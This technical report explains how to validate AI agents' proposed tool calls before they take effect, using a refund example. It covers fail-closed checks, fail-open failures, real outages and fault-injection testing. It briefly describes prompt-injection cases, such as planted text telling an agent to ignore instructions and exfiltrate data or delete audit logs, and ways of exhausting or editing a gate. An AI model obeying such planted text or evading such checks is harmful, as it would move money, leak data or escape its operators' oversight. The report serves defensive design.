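# Fail-closed validation of actions proposed by AI agents: schema, freshness, policy and simulation checks before any side effect

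## Proposed actions, side effects and the checks between them

In fail-closed validation, software checks each action an AI agent proposes before the action has any effect, and allows it to run only if it explicitly passes every check. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a database, a mailbox or a payment service. Because it has these tools, an agent can mistakenly make a payment, delete a file or email a stranger, as well as produce the kind of wrong text a chatbot might.

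### How an agent acts

A language model produces text, and other software carries out the actions it proposes. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer first supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies its inputs. The model receives this list with the user's message. If a tool seems useful, the model emits a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Claude's requests also include a unique identifier, which is used to match each result to its request, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The application then runs the operation and returns the output to the model, which answers the user or emits another request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop, in which the application also runs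 the code.

Take an online shop whose support agent has a refund tool. A customer paid $240 for an order and has already received $100 back. She writes in again, and the model emits this:

```
tool:       issue_refund
arguments:  order = 7731, amount = 180, currency = USD
```

No money has moved yet. The request is a few dozen characters in the memory of the shop's software. If the software forwards it and the payment service pays, the customer will have received $280 in refunds on a $240 order. The shop can refund at most another $140.

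In many deployments, nothing checks an agent's payment request before the payment is made. When Microsoft presented its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026, it traced a call under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The client fetches the list of tools from a server, the model picks one and fills in the arguments, the client sends the request, and the server executes it. The protocol has no built-in step to decide whether this agent may call this tool with these arguments now. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) makes the same criticism of most agent frameworks, which forward the model's call with little or no examination. Both Microsoft and *AEGIS* offer software to add the missing check.

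### The basic terms

A *proposed action*, which developers also call a tool call, is a structured request from an agent that no software has carried out yet. It contains a tool name and arguments. A *side effect* is a change outside the checking software that others can observe or that is hard to undo, such as a refund.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use "candidate action" to mean nearly the same thing as "proposed action". A candidate action is one that the system is about to execute and a monitor can still block before it takes effect. Their term is slightly broader because it covers any security-sensitive action. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, likewise includes reading a protected record among the actions to control. Reading a personnel file changes nothing, but the model can then put the contents in an email.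 Such reads deserve checks too, although the refund example does not include them.

A *check* is one layer that examines a proposed action and returns a *verdict*. The valid verdicts are allow, reject, and hold for approval, which pauses the action until a person decides. Anything else, including an error message or no reply, counts as reject, which makes the system *fail-closed*. The *gate* is the full sequence of checks plus the final step that executes the action.

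Other authors use different terms. Yuan and colleagues call their verdicts allow, block and pending, while Microsoft uses allow, deny and require approval. The word "gate" has a less consistent meaning. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use it for a single control that sorts commands, one at a time, into classes of consequences.

A single rejection stops an action. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, a derived "deny" overrides any "allow". Chinaei puts independent layers in series so that an attacker has to get past all of them at once.

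### Why a well-formed request can be wrong

The $180 request is well formed. The tool and the order exist, and the amount is positive and below the order price. At least three different sequences of events could have produced it.

The model may have made a mistake. Perhaps the record listed both the price and the earlier refund, and the model failed to subtract. Approving the agent's instructions beforehand can't rule this out, because agents improvise. Taneja and Weber had a live agent follow the documentation of 39 "skills", which are packaged instructions for agents, and recorded the 144 commands it ran. Only two appeared word for word in the documentation. Fifty, or 34.7%, belonged to a class of consequences found in none of the code blocks in the skill's documentation. These departures were not necessarily errors, since none of the agent's rewordings fell into a more severe class than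 the documentation itself. The test covered only one agent and used Taneja and Weber's own product to classify the commands, but it shows that the commands an agent runs can differ considerably from the text someone reviewed.

The second possible history is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user or operator. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a command to ignore earlier instructions and send internal data to an outside address. The attack works because the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Ring-0 by Default*).

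*Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' authorization rules, assumes that text planted by an attacker can influence the operation, its arguments and the order of calls. A trustworthy retrieval tool doesn't prevent this, because it can accurately return what an attacker wrote. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent meant to summarize customer feedback that, after an injection, emits a database query that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. In the shop, the customer's email might contain a sentence disguised as an internal note that a manager has approved $180.

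A request can also be correct when the model forms it but out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose the agent read the order at 10:00, when no refund existed, and a human colleague refunded $100 at 10:02. The agent's proposal arrives at 10:03 but reflects the order as it stood at 10:00. Repetition can do similar damage, even with a proper refund of $140, if the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost and the agent sends the request again. *Agenra* allows for the outcome of an attempt to remain unknown after a tool failure. Microsoft lists agents that retry aggressively against a failing server among the risks of MCP.

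All three histories produce the same line of text. Even a good detector for planted instructions would let through the arithmetic slip and the stale request. Palumbo and colleagues therefore treat the agent as a black box. Their monitor uses only the attempt to send the email and the events that came before it, regardless of why the agent made the attempt. A refund gate can work the same way, enforcing the $140 limit whatever led the model to write 180.

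### The parts of the gate

The gate described here has four kinds of check and a final step. Each looks for a different fault.

| Part | What it establishes | The $180 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Whether the request is complete and in the agreed form, for a tool that exists | Passes |
| Freshness check | Whether the request is recent and has not arrived before | Passes, if new |
| Policy check | Whether the rules allow the action, given the records as they stand now | Fails: only $140 remains |
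| Simulation check | What would change if the action ran, and whether that is acceptable | Fails: $280 refunded on $240 |
| Final step | Rechecks, uses up the authorization and executes once | Never begins |

The gate checks the proposed amount against $140, a figure from the shop's own records. The proposed amount is the only information the gate takes from the agent to decide whether that amount is right.

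### Origins in computer security

The design is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, examined computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Locks and guards kept outsiders away, but it was harder to protect against what the study called the malicious user, who has legitimate access and can run his own programs.

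The study proposed a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to reach another program, data or a device, the monitor first checks the attempt against a list of what the user or program may do. The list can be a matrix with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can rely on a monitor that its subjects can alter. It must always be invoked; any program that bypasses it becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for complete analysis and testing; otherwise, there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

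The study applied these requirements to the HIS 635, a computer of the time, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but lifted that restriction for most of the operating system, including when it was working on a user's behalf, so the check did not always happen. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to examine. According to the study, the concept also presupposes properly identified users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

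Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles, two of which underlie the gate. *Complete mediation* requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be suspicious of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

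*Fail-safe defaults* means that access is denied unless a rule grants it. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" credits the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The paper argues that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, which people quickly notice, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed. A fail-closed gate extends the same default to its checks by blocking an action when a check errs or lacks data.

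Current agent systems borrow directly from this. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system and evaluates each one before execution, so a denied operation never takes effect, whereas a system that watches and reacts can respond only afterwards. Taneja and Weber grade their own product against Anderson's three requirements and claim to meet only one in full, that the monitor is always invoked. Tamper-proofing is partial because an agent that can run commands on the same machine can edit the configuration that installs the control. Verifiability depends on a program that matches the surface form of commands.

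### What a language model changes

Anderson's matrix records stable permissions, such as whether a user may write to a file. The shop's support agent has permission to issue refunds, so such a matrix would let the $180 through. Whether the refund is right depends on amounts, recent events and what influenced the agent. In an email example from Palumbo and colleagues, using the same tool to send a message is safe when the body draws only on a public document, but unsafe when it draws on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file.

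*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can hold back an agent's effects until it has decided on them. Authorization often depends on provenance, meaning where the data and instructions behind an action came from, which a monitor can only approximate. It also depends on intent, which the monitor cannot specify in advance. If the monitor could only allow or refuse an action, it would have to err towards refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. The hold verdict lets it defer doubtful cases, but resolving them takes people's time. Taneja and Weber expect operators to switch off any control that interrupts them on every consequential action. They offer no data for this, but it is plausible.

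An action can also be forbidden without being malicious. Taneja and Weber examined 66,192 published skill versions and found 705 that three scanners and the registry's own automated judge all rated clean. Yet these 705 instructed the agent to do things that, in their reading, two common security standards prohibit, such as downloading a script from the network and running it in one step. A hand audit of 100 cases confirmed 92 and found no sign of malice in those. One publisher accounted for 506 of the 705, so the practice is less widespread than the total suggests. Still, a gate has to check whether this operator permits the action on this machine today, even when the action isn't malicious.

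This leaves much of the responsibility with whoever writes the rules. *Agenra* acknowledges that the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy, and that if a compromised directory supplies a wrong address, the monitor will follow its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong result. If a shop's policy doesn't state that total refunds may not exceed the order price, its policy check will pass the $180.

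### What the gate is not

Other defences address the same problem at different points. Training the model reduces the share of bad proposals, while the gate determines whether each proposal runs. Rules written into the prompt leave that decision with the model. Li and colleagues judge that such rules satisfy none of Anderson's three requirements, and in an internal Microsoft test with 45 adversarial and 15 valid prompts, agents restrained by prompt alone violated policy at a rate of 26.67%. Filtering the model's text catches objectionable language but can miss a wrong refund accompanied by a polite, plausible message. Logs record an action only after the agent has attempted it. Sandboxing restricts which files, networks and tools the agent can reach, so it can block the refund tool entirely but cannot distinguish a $140 refund from a $180 one.

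## Rejecting by default when a check fails or data is missing

A fail-closed gate allows a refund only if the schema, freshness, policy and simulation checks all explicitly allow it. If any check rejects the refund or returns no result, the gate rejects it. Otherwise, if any check returns a hold, the gate holds the refund.

"Every check allowed it" and "no check rejected it" are equivalent while all the checks work, but not when one breaks. Suppose the shop's refund records are offline when the agent proposes the $180 refund. The policy and simulation checks both read those records, so neither can detect that only $140 remains. Neither rejects the refund, so a gate that blocks only rejected actions would pay the $180.

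### What counts as a failure

| Condition | Example from the refund gate | Mistake that lets the action through |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | The policy check crashes on an order with a blank price | Treating the crash as "no objection" |
| Timeout | The refund records take 30 seconds to load | Giving up on the check and moving on |
| Unreachable service | The simulation service is restarting | Skipping simulation until it is back |
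| Missing or unknown field | The request omits the currency, or adds a field that no check understands | Guessing the currency, or ignoring the extra field |
| Unreadable or outdated policy | The rules file is corrupt, or predates a lower refund limit | Reading a corrupt file as an empty one, or applying the old limit |
| Unrecognized verdict | A check returns "deny" and the gate looks only for "reject" | Allowing whatever is not a "reject" |

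Two checks can easily end up using different words for the same verdict. Yuan and colleagues' software returns "block" where Microsoft's returns "deny", so a gate that combines the two has to translate each word it knows and reject the action if it receives any other. The gate also has to discard an "allow" that arrives after the time limit, because the records may have changed in the meantime.

The definition of "outdated" should also depend on how often the data changes. A shop may change its refund rules only a few times a year, so the gate can keep the last valid copy for, say, an hour and continue working through a brief policy server outage. It can't do the same with the refund balance, which changes with every refund. An hour-old balance might not include the earlier $100, and the policy check would then miss it.

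Developers have shipped most of these mistakes. GCVE's *CWE-636*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 129 records under the heading "failing open". OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, installed plugins even when its security scan of them failed. Its maintainers fixed this in March 2026 and rated it low in severity, since an operator still had to choose an untrusted package and could see that the scan had failed. OpenClaw also processed messages from the chat service Mattermost without applying its direct-message policy when the channel-type field was missing. An extension of the content management system Grav let users with only general API access read, change and delete objects in any directory without configured permissions.

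Unknown fields cause the same problem. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a 2026 record for fast-jwt, a library that verifies signed access tokens. A token can list extensions that the recipient must understand. The standard requires the recipient to refuse the token if it doesn't understand one of them, but fast-jwt accepted such tokens.

### The rule in code

In a fail-closed version, the result is a reject from the first line, and only a full set of allows can change it to an allow:

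```
decide(action):
    result = REJECT
    try:
        rules = load_rules()            # error if missing, corrupt or expired
        verdicts = []
        for check in [schema, freshness, policy, simulation]:
            verdicts.add(run(check, action, rules, limit = 500 ms))
        if all four verdicts are ALLOW:
            result = ALLOW
        else if each of the four is ALLOW or HOLD:
            result = HOLD
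    catch any error or timeout:
        result = REJECT
    return result
```

The common version that fails open is shorter:

```
decide(action):
    for rule in load_rules() or []:     # no file: empty list
        try:
            if run(rule, action) == REJECT:
                return REJECT
        catch any error:
            log(error)                  # carries on with the next rule
    return ALLOW
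```

This second program catches errors, logs them and rejects any action that fails a rule. But when the refund records are offline, the rule that compares $180 with the remaining $140 raises an error, and the program logs it and moves on to the next rule. If no other rule rejects the action, the function returns ALLOW, so the error is logged but the loss isn't prevented.

The same program allows everything if the rules file is missing, because an empty list contains no rule that rejects. Rewriting the test as "all verdicts are ALLOW" wouldn't help by itself, since most programming languages treat any statement about all members of an empty list as true. The fail-closed version avoids this by naming the four checks in the code and requiring a verdict from each. The policy check must likewise reject any action that no rule covers.

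The gate's process can also crash before it returns anything, and a default inside the function can't handle that case. The final step, which alone holds the credentials for the payment service, must therefore pay only when it receives an ALLOW for this action.

### Why an error must not count as permission

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes failing open to designers' wish to "fail functional", which means keeping the product working, with little administration, when part of it breaks. Its example is a network switch, which normally uses a table of addresses to send traffic only to the port where the recipient is connected. When the table overflows, some switches send traffic to every port instead. An attacker can flood the switch with forged addresses to fill the table, and then listen to other people's traffic.

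An attacker can similarly exploit a gate that fails open by slowing the policy check past its time limit, so that a bad refund goes through unchecked. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), a design for separating an agent's reasoning from its execution, lists attempts to exhaust the validation layer among the attacks a system must expect. Such an attack could be as ordinary as a flood of requests or one request that takes very long to evaluate.

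An attacker can exploit a failure without causing it. According to a September 2026 record that GCVE reproduces, Craft CMS, software for running websites, treated a lost database connection as a sign that it wasn't installed yet, and then opened its installation functions to anonymous visitors. The flaw gave an attacker no way to bring down the database, but someone who already had a guest session could wait for an outage and then read secrets such as the site's security key.

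Checks also tend to crash or time out on the actions that most need them. An order with a partial refund and a corrected price is more likely than an ordinary order to crash a badly written check and to confuse the model. An agent stuck in a loop can send so many requests that the checks time out, and a gate that fails open would then let the malfunctioning agent's actions through unchecked.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) included mistakes of this kind in the 2025 edition of its list of the ten main risks to web applications, as category A10, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* summarizes the category as error handling that leaves a system insecure during unexpected events, with failing open as an example and failing closed among the remedies. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the category's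 24 weaknesses. Besides failing open, they include missing parameters, extra parameters, unexpected return values and a missing default case, which together cover much of the table above. They also include uncaught exceptions and null pointer errors, which can crash a program and take its whole service down, so A10 doesn't justify letting checks crash even if nothing gets through.

### What refusing costs

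Suppose each of the four checks depends on its own service, each service is up 99.9% of the time, and the services fail independently. The chance that all four are up is

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.996.

If the shop's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, the gate rejects about 40 of them solely because of an outage.

The 40 false rejections a day are an average, and they would come in clusters. 0.4% of a year is 35 hours, and the shop averages 417 actions an hour, so it could go weeks without a false rejection and then have hundreds in an afternoon. If all four checks read one database and that database causes all the outages, the checks fail together, and the average drops to about 10 a day.

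A second copy of each service reduces false rejections much further. If the copies fail independently, both are down one time in a million, which would leave about one false rejection every 25 days. But the failures may not be independent, since two copies of a program that receive the same bad data will crash together.

Whether refusing is worth its price depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an unchecked action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *C* the cost of refusing or delaying it. Letting the action through costs *p* × *L* on average, so the gate should reject when

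*p* × *L* > *C*.

Refusing has a downside only when the action was harmless, so the right-hand side should strictly be (1 − *p*) × *C*. The difference hardly matters when *p* is small.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of proposed refunds are wrong, a wrong refund loses $100, and delaying a refund costs $2 in staff time and goodwill. Paying a refund without the check then loses $1 on average, while refusing it loses $2. For the day's 40 affected actions, the shop would lose $40 by paying without the check and $80 by refusing, so with these figures it should fail open.

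This calculation depends on the 1% rate, which the shop measured on ordinary days with the gate working. If one of the 40 requests comes from an attacker who caused the outage, that request is certain to lose $100 and the other 39 lose an average of $1 each, so failing open costs $139, compared with $80 for refusing. A single bad request is enough to make refusing less expensive, and an attacker who can switch off the check has no reason to stop at one request or at $100. The 1% rate holds only as long as nobody can trigger the outage or wait for it, which is hard to establish when anyone can reach the check by emailing the shop.

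The formula allows exceptions. The relevant *p* is the chance of harm given that the remaining checks have allowed the action, and it can be very low for a check that duplicates others. *L* can also be small. If a check only limits how many messages an agent may send per hour, an hour without it may do little damage. An operator who accepts this risk should change the check from required to advisory beforehand, so that the choice isn't left to the programmer who writes the error handler.

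### Two agent systems that let calls through

Some builders of agent checks let an action proceed when a check crashes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested an agent that handles bookings in a simulated airline. Before the agent changes a booking, small programs called "gates" (policy checks, in this report's terms) compare the change with the airline's rules and the current database. If a gate raises an exception, the test software records the error and lets the original call run, so that bugs in the gates don't block valid changes.

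Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, made a similar choice for an in-car assistant that controls windows, climate and navigation. Their software runs 25 checks on each draft the model produces. It ignores any check that has an internal error, so a defective check can't block a well-formed draft.

This is a serious argument when there are 25 checks. If each check crashed independently on one draft in 1,000, a fail-closed version would block about 2.5% of all drafts because of its own bugs. A task counts toward the benchmark's main score only if the assistant succeeds in all three attempts, so even rare false blocks would lower that score.

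The in-car system can also let a draft reach the simulated car with a violation that its checks had already found. When a check finds a violation, the model revises the draft, for a limited number of rounds. If violations remain after the last round, the model, or possibly a stronger one, revises the draft once more, and the software releases the result without checking it again. A fail-closed gate would treat running out of rounds as a failure and reject the draft.

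Both choices make sense for a benchmark, where a wrongly blocked call causes at most a failed task, and so does a wrong change to a booking. *L* and *C* are then about equal, so under the break-even rule a call should go through unless it is more likely to be harmful than harmless. At a real airline, *L* might be a passenger's cancelled flight. The booking tools in Reddy and colleagues' benchmark carry out forbidden changes without any error message, so when a check crashes, the agent can again make such changes unchecked. The rate of completed tasks was higher with the checks than without, and this result doesn't depend on failing open.

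### Outages caused by checks

On 12 June 2025, a fault in a policy check disrupted Google Cloud worldwide. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), which relays Google's preliminary account, gives the duration as three hours. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's later full report. Willison (2025) quotes the same account of the cause.

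Every request to Google's programming interfaces passes through a system called Service Control, which checks authorization, policy and quotas. On 29 May, Google added code for further quota checks and rolled it out region by region. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and none existed during the rollout, so nobody saw it fail. On 12 June, a policy change introduced a record with blank fields, and Google's systems copied the record around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the error caused by the blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

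Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40. But in some of the larger regions, the restarting programs all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the knock-on effects ended after 6 pm Pacific time, more than seven hours after the start. Ventrata warned its customers that online orders and payments might not go through. A shop that handles 10,000 actions a day would turn away about 1,250 of them if its gate rejected everything for three hours.

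Google's response included promises to split Service Control into isolated parts so that the system can still serve requests if a check fails, and to improve its testing so that programs handle errors correctly and "if need be fail open". The break-even rule supports failing open for a quota check, because a few hours of requests above quota do Google little harm compared with a worldwide outage. The case for failing open is much weaker for authorization checks, and Google's wording doesn't distinguish between the two.

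Besides failing open, Google promised to roll out policy data gradually, leaving time to validate it and detect problems. A gate can go further and apply the fail-closed rule to policy updates, rejecting any update with blank fields and using the last valid policy until it expires. With that rule in place, the bad record would not have blocked any requests, and every request would still have been checked.

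Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, lets each operator choose whether to reject a request when a check can't be completed. Its *Dynamic Admission Control* documentation describes "admission webhooks", which are outside programs that Kubernetes calls before it accepts a request to create or change something. *Mutating* webhooks run first and may alter the request, and *validating* webhooks then accept or reject it. If a webhook errs or times out, Kubernetes follows the `failurePolicy` setting. `Fail`, the default, rejects the request, and `Ignore` lets it continue.

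Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends the `Ignore` failure policy for mutating webhooks, combined with a validating check of the final state. If the program that fills in a missing label is down, requests that already have the label still go through, and the validating check rejects the rest. This pattern also suits agents. A helper that adds a default currency to a refund can fail open if a fail-closed schema check later rejects any refund without a currency.

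Some vendors fail open for validation too. Styra, which sells policy software, advises in *Fail Open Mitigation* that validating webhooks covering all of a cluster's resources should not fail closed, and that operators should use monitoring to find violations that get through. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* (version 2.13) lists `Ignore` as the default for the Kubernetes add-on's webhooks. Finding violations afterwards is reasonable when an operator can delete the offending object, but the shop would have to ask a customer to send $180 back.

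Fail-closed checks can also block their own repair. In an example from Kubernetes, a webhook rejects any new program that lacks a certain label, and the webhook's own server lacks it. When the machine running that server fails, Kubernetes tries to start the server elsewhere, but the surviving copy of the webhook rejects it. Two webhooks that check each other can also deadlock if both go down. The recommended remedy is to exclude the webhook's own namespace from its checks. Likewise, restarting an agent gate's policy service can't require that service's approval. People need a separate way to make repairs that the agent can't access, because otherwise the agent could bypass the gate during an outage.

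### When refusing is itself dangerous

Rejecting an action is safe only if things can stay as they are. A refund can wait until the afternoon, but in a chemical plant, pressure may be rising while the gate rejects a command to open a valve because the simulation service has timed out. In that case, *C* in the break-even formula is at least as large as *L*.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, in 1996 is a warning against stopping on every error. Two units measured the rocket's orientation, but the second offered no protection because both ran the same software and had the same fault. Saylor Academy quotes a passage that criticizes the rule that a software exception should halt the processor. Because of that rule, the rocket's systems switched off both units while they were still healthy. The passage suggests that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates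 instead.

A best estimate can replace a missing sensor reading, but it is a poor reason to approve an action. A fail-open gate would let a refund through because it is probably fine. Where rejecting an action could leave a plant unsafe, engineers should define a safe fallback in advance, such as opening a relief valve to a fixed position, shutting down in a set order or handing control to an operator. The gate still rejects the agent's proposal, and separate software carries out the fallback.

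The fallback works only if the agent can't choose it or supply its arguments. Otherwise, the agent could obtain an unchecked action by causing an error. The plant's own sensors should trigger the fallback, without relying on the services that may have failed. Engineers also have to assume that an attacker will trigger it on purpose, because an emergency shutdown that is safe once may be ruinous if someone can cause it every hour.

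### Testing the rule by fault injection

Reading the code won't establish that a gate fails closed, because the errors may occur in libraries, network connections and configuration files. *Fault injection* means causing the failures deliberately and watching what happens. For the refund gate, the tester replaces the payment service with a stand-in that only counts the payments it receives, and then breaks each check in turn:

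```
for check in [schema, freshness, policy, simulation]:
    for fault in [stop, delay, empty reply, cut-off reply,
                  unknown verdict, blank field]:
        reset the order to $100 refunded and the counter to 0
        inject(fault, check)
        propose a $140 refund with a new identifier
        wait past the time limit
        remove the fault and wait again
        confirm that the counter is still 0
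```

The test uses a $140 refund, which a healthy gate would allow. If the tester stopped the policy check and used the $180 refund, the simulation check would still catch the excess and block the payment, and the tester could mistake this for the gate failing closed. The identifier is new because the freshness check would reject a repeated one and hide the fault. The tester also needs a run without any fault, in which the counter must reach 1, because a gate that rejects everything would otherwise pass all 24 tests.

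Waiting again after removing the fault catches an "allow" decision that was delayed until the service recovered. Further runs should cover two faults at once, a crash of the gate's process halfway through a decision, and a rules file that is missing, empty, corrupt or expired.

These tests don't need a language model. Fokou tested *PARALLAX* by injecting tool calls directly at the point of execution, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. A script can do the same here, which makes the tests repeatable and practical to run after every change.

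Google's outage suggests two additions to the tests. Google had rolled out the faulty code to every region without it ever running, so the test data must include unusual cases, such as a policy with blank fields, that trigger rarely used code. The tester should also watch the recovery under load, because clients retrying thousands of rejected requests at once can bring the service down again. *Randomized exponential backoff*, which Service Control lacked, prevents this by making each client wait longer after every failure, with some random variation so that the clients don't all retry together.

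The tests have to use the same configuration as the live system. In Kubernetes, a single word in a settings file determines whether a check fails closed or open, and someone may have changed it during the last outage to restore service.

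## Schema checks and the exact form of the action

The schema check rejects malformed requests and turns each accepted request into a single exact description of the action, called the *canonical form*. The later checks, any human approver and the final step all use this description. Without it, the policy check could examine one action while the payment service carried out another.

The model sends the $180 refund as text in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a common format for tool calls:

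```
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order": "7731", "currency": "USD", "amount": "180.00" }
}
```

### Parsing strictly

The JSON standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), recommends but does not require that the names within an object be unique, so two programs can read the same text differently. If a request gives the amount twice, first as 140.00 and then as 180.00, many programs keep the last value, some report an error and others return both. A policy check that reads 140.00 would allow a refund that the payment service reads as 180.00. The gate therefore has to reject repeated names during parsing, because a parser that keeps only the last value leaves no sign of the repetition for the schema check to detect.

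The standard also allows parsers to accept extensions that aren't JSON and to set their own limits on size and nesting. The gate's developers should turn the extensions off and choose the limits themselves.

Programs agree exactly on whole numbers only up to 2⁵³ − 1, about nine quadrillion. Beyond that, a program that uses the common double-precision format reads order number 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, which may be another customer's order. The refund request avoids this by sending the order number as text. It also sends the amount as text. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, recommends this for money because double-precision numbers can't represent most amounts in dollars and cents exactly.

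### Checking the request against the schema

The gate next looks up the tool name in its own list and rejects the request unless it finds an exact match. It then compares the arguments with the tool's schema:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["order", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "order":     { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[1-9][0-9]{0,9}$" },
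    "amount":    { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[1-9][0-9]{0,2}\\.[0-9]{2}$" },
    "currency":  { "enum": ["USD"] },
    "refund_to": { "enum": ["original_payment", "store_credit"],
                   "default": "original_payment" }
  }
}
```

The pattern for the amount allows one to three digits, a point and two more digits, so it limits refunds to between $1.00 and $999.99. The `additionalProperties` line rejects any field that the schema doesn't list. Small changes to the refund request would fail as follows:

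| Change to the request | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| The tool is `refund_order` | No such tool |
| The amount is the number 180 | Wrong type |
| The amount is "-180.00" or "1800.00" | Out of range |
| The currency is absent | Missing required field |
| A field `note` contains "manager approved" | Unknown field |

Schemas can also express conditions. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) says that the July 2026 release of MCP lets tool authors use the full 2020-12 version of JSON Schema. Its example is a bank transfer tool whose schema requires an approval code for amounts above $10,000. The schema also accepts the fields for an internal transfer or those for an international one, but not a mixture. Such schemas can refer to definitions stored at outside addresses, which a validator shouldn't fetch automatically, because whoever controls the address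 could then change the validation rules.

### From the request to the canonical form

The accepted request doesn't say where the money should go, because the model omitted `refund_to`. In JSON Schema, `default` only documents a value, and validators don't have to insert it. If the field stayed empty, the policy check might assume the original card while the payment service issued store credit. The gate therefore writes `original_payment` into the request, using the default set in advance by the published schema. It would have to guess a missing currency, because the schema requires that field and provides no default.

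The gate then replaces each name with the identifier of the object it refers to. Customers know the order as 7731, but the shop's database might identify it as `order/5b21`. "Original payment" likewise becomes `payment/90c4`, the identifier of a particular card payment. If the lookup finds no order, or two storefronts each have an order 7731, the gate rejects the request.

Finally, the gate encodes the result so that the same content always produces the same characters. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785, gives rules for this. It is an informational document rather than an internet standard. The rules remove spaces between elements, sort the fields of every object by name, keep lists in their original order and write each number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. Values that JSON can't represent, such as infinity, must stop the process with an error. The refund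 now looks like this, on a single line that is broken here to fit:

```
{"arguments":{"amount":"180.00","currency":"USD",
"order":"order/5b21","refund_to":"payment/90c4"},"tool":"issue_refund"}
```

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns this line into a *digest* of 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing the amount by a cent or the payment by one letter changes the digest, so the final step can use it to confirm that it is executing the action the checks allowed. Two legitimate $20 refunds on the same order have the same digest because it identifies only the content of an action, so the gate needs a nonce to tell them apart.

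The scheme does not change text values, so "180.0" and "180.00" would have different digests even though they are the same amount. The schema therefore accepts only one spelling. A customer's name can cause the same problem if it contains an accented letter that Unicode can encode in two ways. These mismatches usually lead to a needless rejection, which is less serious than giving different actions the same digest.

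An example in *Faramesh*, Fatmi's (2026) paper about his company's authorization software, comes close to that mistake. It shows three requests to send an email. The second only reorders the fields, but the third has a space after the message text and an extra field with an empty value. The software drops the space and the extra field and gives all three requests the same digest. The space doesn't matter in an email that says "ok", but it could in a password or in program code, and RFC 8785 would preserve it. Speed doesn't justify a less careful method, since producing the canonical form took a median of 0.42 milliseconds in Fatmi's own benchmark on one workstation.

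A canonical form can also describe what the tool does. *AIRGuard* (2026) translates each call into a type of capability, a concrete target, an expected effect and the resource that most directly led the agent to propose it. If the shop had a second tool, `adjust_payment`, that could also send money back, a rule about returning money would cover both tools, while a rule about `issue_refund` would miss the second.

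### What strict tool definitions guarantee

Many model providers can enforce a schema while the model generates its request. A model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, after scoring every possible next token. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes *constrained decoding*, in which software tracks which tokens the schema permits at each point and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, so the model can't choose them. For instance, if the schema permits only USD as the value of `currency`, the model can't write any other value there.

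Developers typically turn this on by marking a tool definition as strict. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends doing so for models on its Bedrock service, as well as banning additional fields and using fixed lists of values where possible. It also warns that strict definitions don't replace validation by the application.

Constrained decoding controls which token comes next, but the output can still be incomplete if the model reaches its length limit before finishing the request. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of one model's answers to mathematics problems. Those answers were worked solutions, which are longer than a refund request, but a tool call that contains a whole file or a long email can also reach the limit.

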